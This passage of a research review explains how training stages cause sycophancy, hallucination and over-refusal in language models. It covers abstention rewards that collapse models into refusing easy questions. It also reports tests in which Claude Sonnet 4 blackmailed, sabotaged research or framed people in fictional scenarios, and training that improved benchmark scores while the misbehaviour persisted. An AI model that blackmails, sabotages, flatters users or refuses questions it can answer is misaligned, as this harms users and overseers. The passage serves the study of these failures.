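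By this account, the medicine error may have begun in pretraining, because the user gave the opinion before the model answered. If the model had given the warning and then withdrawn it when the user objected, post-training would be the more likely source.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on each stage of three open models, including Tülu 3, which Yao and colleagues also tested. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses. On the opinion test, 50% means the model agrees and disagrees equally often.

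| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
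| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is evidence against the view that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in small open models. Human preferences could still be partly responsible, because larger models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The largest increase late in training, 11.7 points in OLMo 3's agreement with opinions, came from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

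Differences between the tests probably explain why the base models' high scores for abandoning correct answers seem to contradict Yao and colleagues. Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason and measured only which letter the model chose. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with arguments and citations, and had another model grade the free-form replies, which base models often garble. Skipping a checkpoint can also mislead. SmolLM3's score fell to 24.5% during an intermediate stage before fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%, so comparing only the base and fine-tuned versions would suggest that fine-tuning had reduced the behaviour.

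### Tracing the behaviour to training data

To find which data taught a behaviour, researchers can look for examples that activate its direction inside the model. Anthropic researchers introduced a general way to find such directions in 2025, called *persona vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps:

1. Write two opposing instructions, one that elicits a trait such as sycophancy and one that suppresses it.
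2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Have a second model score each answer for the trait and for coherence, and discard those that don't fit.
4. Average the model's internal activity over each remaining set of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

A persona vector is the difference between a model's internal activity under two opposing instructions. For hallucination, one instruction could be to invent details and the other to admit what the model doesn't know. Researchers then add the vector to the model's activity as it runs to check that the trait becomes stronger.

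Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a sycophancy vector from OLMo 3 after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and the vector still steered the finished assistant. The model can therefore represent sycophancy long before it becomes an assistant. The result doesn't show how often the early model is sycophantic without steering, because the researchers prompted it to be sycophantic in order to extract the vector.

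Researchers can add a vector for a behavior such as hallucination during fine-tuning, as Tang and colleagues did, or use one to screen the data beforehand. If fine-tuning examples produce activations far along the sycophancy vector, training on them may make the model more sycophantic.

Yang and colleagues used a related direction, taken from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers to opinion questions, to score the training data of their three models. The score of an example x is

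s(x) = (a(x) − μ) · v,

where a(x) is the average activity over the example's text, μ is the average over all the training data, and v is the sycophancy direction with length 1. Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and fine-tuning data scored higher in Tülu 3. But the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model all came from fine-tuning.

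These scores may not measure what the model learned from the data, for two reasons. First, in preference training a model learns from the difference between the answer people chose and the one they rejected, so the average score of the data may matter little. The chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which suggests that preference training did favour sycophancy. Second, the high-scoring examples tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", and often described named people. Since the researchers derived the direction from questions that open with a user's biography, it may partly detect personal, friendly text.

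Steering gave mixed support. Strengthening the direction raised sycophancy scores (out of 100) from 23 to 50 in SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but only from 27 to 28 in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues call the data scores suggestive, not proof of a cause. A direct test would retrain one of the models without its four highest-scoring datasets and compare it with a copy retrained without the same amount of other fine-tuning data.

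## Correcting a cause, and what else the correction changes

A developer who has found the likely cause of an error can try to correct it in five ways. Suppose a model invents birthdays because its training rewarded lucky guesses. The developer could add examples of "I don't know" to the training data, reward that answer directly, choose between models by a test score that penalises errors, shift the model's internal activity towards "unfamiliar", or instruct it to admit when it doesn't know. Each of these might reduce invented birthdays, but their side effects differ.

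### Training data

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared changes to the data with changes to the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer multi-step questions by searching Wikipedia. Some copies started with reinforcement learning, while others first learned to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model.

The effect of adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning depended on whether the model had first gone through the imitation stage. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, a copy that had skipped imitation abstained on 52% of test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. A copy that had gone through imitation abstained on under 2%, probably because imitation had left it answering every question, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes produces.

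Adding abstentions to the imitated searches worked a little better, but their share of the examples hardly mattered. The model abstained on 11–13% of test questions whether abstentions made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples. The choice of examples seems to matter more than their number, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment with abstention and Xue and colleagues' with over-refusal.

### A reward for abstaining

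A reward can discourage guessing more directly. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

The training algorithm was GRPO, which computes each response's advantage as (r − μ)/σ. In the earlier group of eight, with one lucky guess, four wrong answers and three abstentions, training favoured guessing when errors and abstentions both earned zero. If an error earns −1 instead, the lucky guess gets an advantage of about +2.0, each wrong answer −0.9 and each abstention +0.5. These sum to −1.6 for the five guesses and +1.6 for the three abstentions, so training now favours abstaining.

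Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided. After training with a reward that treated abstentions as errors, the model got 52% right and 48% wrong on average and almost never abstained. With the three-valued reward, it got 44% right and 19% wrong and abstained on 37%. The model therefore gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions with the three-valued reward.

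The model did not learn the 50% rule exactly. On the hardest set, without documents, it abstained on 76% of questions, but two thirds of the answers it did give were wrong.

### How the reward can silence a model

Now suppose a question is too hard for the model, and in eight attempts it answers wrongly seven times and abstains once. The abstention gets an advantage of +2.6 and each wrong answer −0.4, so training makes abstention more likely, as it should. But the model uses many of the same weights to decide whether to answer any question, so this training can also make it abstain more often on questions it could answer.

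Eventually, the model may abstain on all eight attempts at an easy question. Every reward then equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, although a right answer would have received a reward of +1. A single right answer among seven abstentions would get an advantage of +2.6, but such answers have become rare. If the model answers only once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups contain any answer.

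Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. Early in training, groups with only errors and abstentions were the most common of those that could affect abstention. With a batch size of 64, the three-valued reward led Llama 3.1 8B to abstain on every question, and learning stopped. Larger batches prevented complete collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training.

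Even a tiny reward can have this effect. Zhang and colleagues gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for an abstention, so answering had the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right exceeded 5%. Without the imitation stage, the search model abstained on 99.9% of questions, although it reached 49% accuracy when abstentions earned no reward. Abstaining takes one step and a successful search takes many, so a model that is still bad at searching learns to abstain first. After the imitation stage, the model abstained on only 24% of questions, even with an abstention reward four times as large.

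Developers usually also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting version, which might be expected to pull it back from silence. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show why it may not. Let s be the probability of answering, v its log-odds, and v₀ the log-odds at the start. The push on v is

s(1 − s) · [m − β(v − v₀)],

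where m is the average gain from answering and β is the strength of the penalty for moving. The factor s(1 − s) multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand attempts, so both forces become 250 times weaker.

In this mathematical model, collapse occurs only when all three conditions hold: answering every question loses points on average, the questions share a limited mechanism for deciding whether to answer, and training rewards abstention.

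Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from about 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same. The median stayed at 100% in all three runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

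A developer could easily miss this, because the average reward rises from below zero towards zero as the model stops answering, which looks like improvement on the training curve. Some algorithms discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help, because the expected push from the reward is unchanged for the same number of sampled answers.

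### Keeping the model answering

Gao and colleagues' remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the other attempts in the group. If at least one attempt is right, an abstention receives −1, the same as an error. If none is right, it receives +1. In the first stage of training, half the data use the ordinary reward, which credits only right answers. Because this reward scores errors and abstentions equally, it weakens the early push towards abstaining. The second stage uses the new reward for all the data.

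The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The last column subtracts one point for each error.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but told to abstain when unsure | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
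| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

Gao and colleagues emphasise KARL's improvement in accuracy over the untrained model. Compared with a model trained with a reward for right answers only, KARL gives almost 14 fewer right answers per hundred questions and 27 fewer wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does more than about one and a half times as much harm as a right answer does good, the simpler three-valued reward is better than KARL.

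The model also has to keep abstaining sometimes during the first stage. When that stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining, the opposite of the collapse into constant abstention. The second stage could not restore abstention because the model never abstained in the sampled attempts.

Two more groups adjust the reward to each question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues estimate the model's success rate p on a question before training and set the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p^0.2. This gives 0.45 for a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 for one it gets right half the time. They lower the reward when the model abstains too often across a batch. After the imitation stage, this method reduced wrong answers from 44% to 28% and right answers only from 55% to 53%. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the advantage of each abstention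 by how often the other attempts succeed. They report better abstention than the three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, in a single training run.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence. The reward scores that confidence for calibration, as in Damani and colleagues' method, and gives extra weight to correct answers. In use, the system withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Because the model reports its confidence every time, training can keep correcting it. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the researchers read confidence from the model's internal activity with a simple classifier, so they have not shown that confidence stated in words would work as well.

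### Letting the user choose the threshold

A fixed confidence threshold of 50% may suit trivia, but someone asking about a medicine will want a higher one. Kalai and colleagues' marking rule allows for this by setting a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried to train one model to follow any threshold stated in the prompt, but its behaviour hardly changed with the threshold.

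*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced this failure to the division by σ in GRPO. In a group with one wrong answer and seven abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.6 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because the larger penalty also makes σ nine times as large. The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare. Che and colleagues independently reached the similar conclusion that, when a model seldom answers, every penalty under GRPO acts like a penalty of 1, which returns the threshold to 50%.

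He and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by σ. Without that division, the highest targets would dominate training, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at a target of 99%. To prevent this, they multiply every reward by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. At b = 1, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one −t. The threshold stays at t because the factor scales all the rewards for a given target equally.

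They trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on eight benchmarks. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The remaining error rate of about 19% was nearly twice the 10% that a 90% target allows. The training had little effect on general ability. With abstention switched off, the model averaged 46.6% across the benchmarks, compared with 47.1% after ordinary reward training, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the same model after ordinary training.

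The control worked much less well on obscure facts. The training questions came from mathematics and HotpotQA, and on new HotpotQA questions both models missed their targets by about one percentage point on average. On SimpleQA Verified, which covers little-known facts, they missed by 37–38 points, almost as much as models with ordinary reward training did.

### Grading, internal activity and instructions

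When another model grades answers during training, a lenient grader encourages guessing even if the reward is well designed. If the grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a wrong answer earns −0.8 on average under the three-valued reward instead of −1, and answering becomes worthwhile above a confidence of 44% instead of 50%.

Grading also affects which models and methods a developer chooses. For example, Kalai and colleagues' check for conflicting answers lowered scores when grading counted only accuracy, but raised them when grading deducted a point for each error.

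Steering a model in deployment by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity affects right answers as well as wrong ones. When Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B towards "unfamiliar", the model lost every answer it would otherwise have given about well-known athletes. A direction also tends to encode more than one property, which may be why strong steering against hallucination cut Llama-3.1-8B's coherence score to 40% and steering towards truthfulness weakened a Llama 3 model's refusals. Adding a direction only during training avoids permanent steering, but it can still change behaviour other than the intended trait.

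Reading a model's internal activity is safer than changing it, because a probe that only reads can withhold a good answer but can't distort it. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe to estimate, while a model is still writing, the chance that its final answer will be right. The system stops the attempt if the estimate falls too low. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, normally solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When the probe stopped 90% of attempts, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for other methods of choosing which attempts to stop. Out of 100 problems, wrong answers would fall from 84 to about 4, and right answers from 16 to about 6.

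Instructions are the easiest correction to make and to reverse, but their effect depends on earlier training. When Gao and colleagues told models to abstain if unsure, Llama abstained on 6% of Natural Questions and Qwen2.5-7B on 33%. Stating a confidence target made almost no difference to models that had not learned to use one.

The table compares one correction of each kind. The figures come from different models and tests, so they show the kind of trade-off to expect but can't be used to rank the methods.

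| Point of action | Mechanism | Measured gain | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: matched harmless requests instead of general ones (Xue and colleagues) | Refusal triggers | Refusals in general dialogue: 57% → 21% | Harmful requests not refused: 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Reward: 0 for abstaining, −1 for errors (Wei and colleagues) | Completion pressure | Wrong answers: 48% → 19% | Right answers: 52% → 44% |
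| Grading: penalty for errors when choosing methods (Kalai and colleagues) | Selection of methods that guess | Wrong answers: 44% → 14% | Right answers: 49% → 42% |
| Internal activity: strong push towards truthfulness (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Direction linked to hallucination | TruthfulQA accuracy: 14% → 26% | Harmful requests answered: 0.8% → 75% |
| Instructions: Claude Fable 5.1's website prompt (Anthropic) | Boundary between answering and refusing | Harmful help: 5.3% → 0.5% | Harmless requests refused: 0% → 0.3% |

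Some corrections, such as safe completions, reduce the trade-off by giving the model a better option than a full answer or a refusal.

### How far corrections carry over

A correction has to work on requests that were not in training, without causing new errors there. Gao and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, but the models also became more cautious on other tasks. After training with the three-valued reward, Llama abstained on 28% of a set of reasoning problems, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. With KARL, it abstained on 11% and its accuracy was 63%. The tendency to abstain evidently generalized more than the ability to judge when abstaining was right.

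The most detailed evidence on transfer concerns a more serious fault than the four errors. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that put it in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tried to stop this.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate of bad behavior only to 15%. They then produced new answers to such scenarios, with the assistant also explaining the ethical reasons for its choice. Training on these reduced the rate to about 3%, or about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the explanations probably caused the larger reduction.

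The researchers also tried examples in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, which are much less like the test, where the model itself has to act. Yet 3 million tokens of advice matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model trained on advice did better on a broader audit of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Claude did not revise each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

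Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this is risky because it removes a sign of the problem but little of the problem itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

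These results don't show that training on reasons always carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first trained on different documents about how they should behave. Nobody has yet run an equivalent of the advice experiment for hallucination or over-refusal.

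### Whether the cause matters

If broad training on good behaviour works, a developer may not need to know what caused an error. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Kutasov et al., 2026) gives some support for this view. In its experiment, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on benchmarks for ten kinds of alignment failure. It found improvements for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

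But a benchmark score can improve while a problem persists elsewhere, as the blackmail scenarios showed. Kutasov and colleagues also chose their broad training partly by looking for the cause of the misbehaviour. They considered whether earlier training had accidentally rewarded it, whether it had spread from training on other skills, or whether safety training had left a gap. The evidence favoured a gap. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools, whereas the test gave the model tools and a task. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped reduce the misbehaviour, even though the model never needed the tools.

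A causal account can therefore help a developer choose training data. A model that refuses harmless requests because they contain refusal triggers needs harmless examples with those triggers, whereas one that overestimates the danger needs examples that teach it to judge danger better. Rewarding abstention suits a model that never learned the botanist's birthday. If the model has stored the date but can't recall it directly, training it to reason before answering might work better, since rewarding abstention could teach it to abstain when it could have answered.

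A causal account can also predict side effects before an expensive training run. Suppose a model gets 60% of its training questions right and the developer plans a penalty of 3 points for each error. Answering everything would score an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points per question, which meets Che and colleagues' first condition for collapse. With a penalty of 1, the average would be +0.2, and their analysis predicts no collapse. A developer who wants the stricter threshold could add easier questions, or train the model to report its confidence and apply the threshold afterwards. Similarly, because false agreement and praise have separate directions, a developer who penalises false agreement should plan to measure and correct praise separately.
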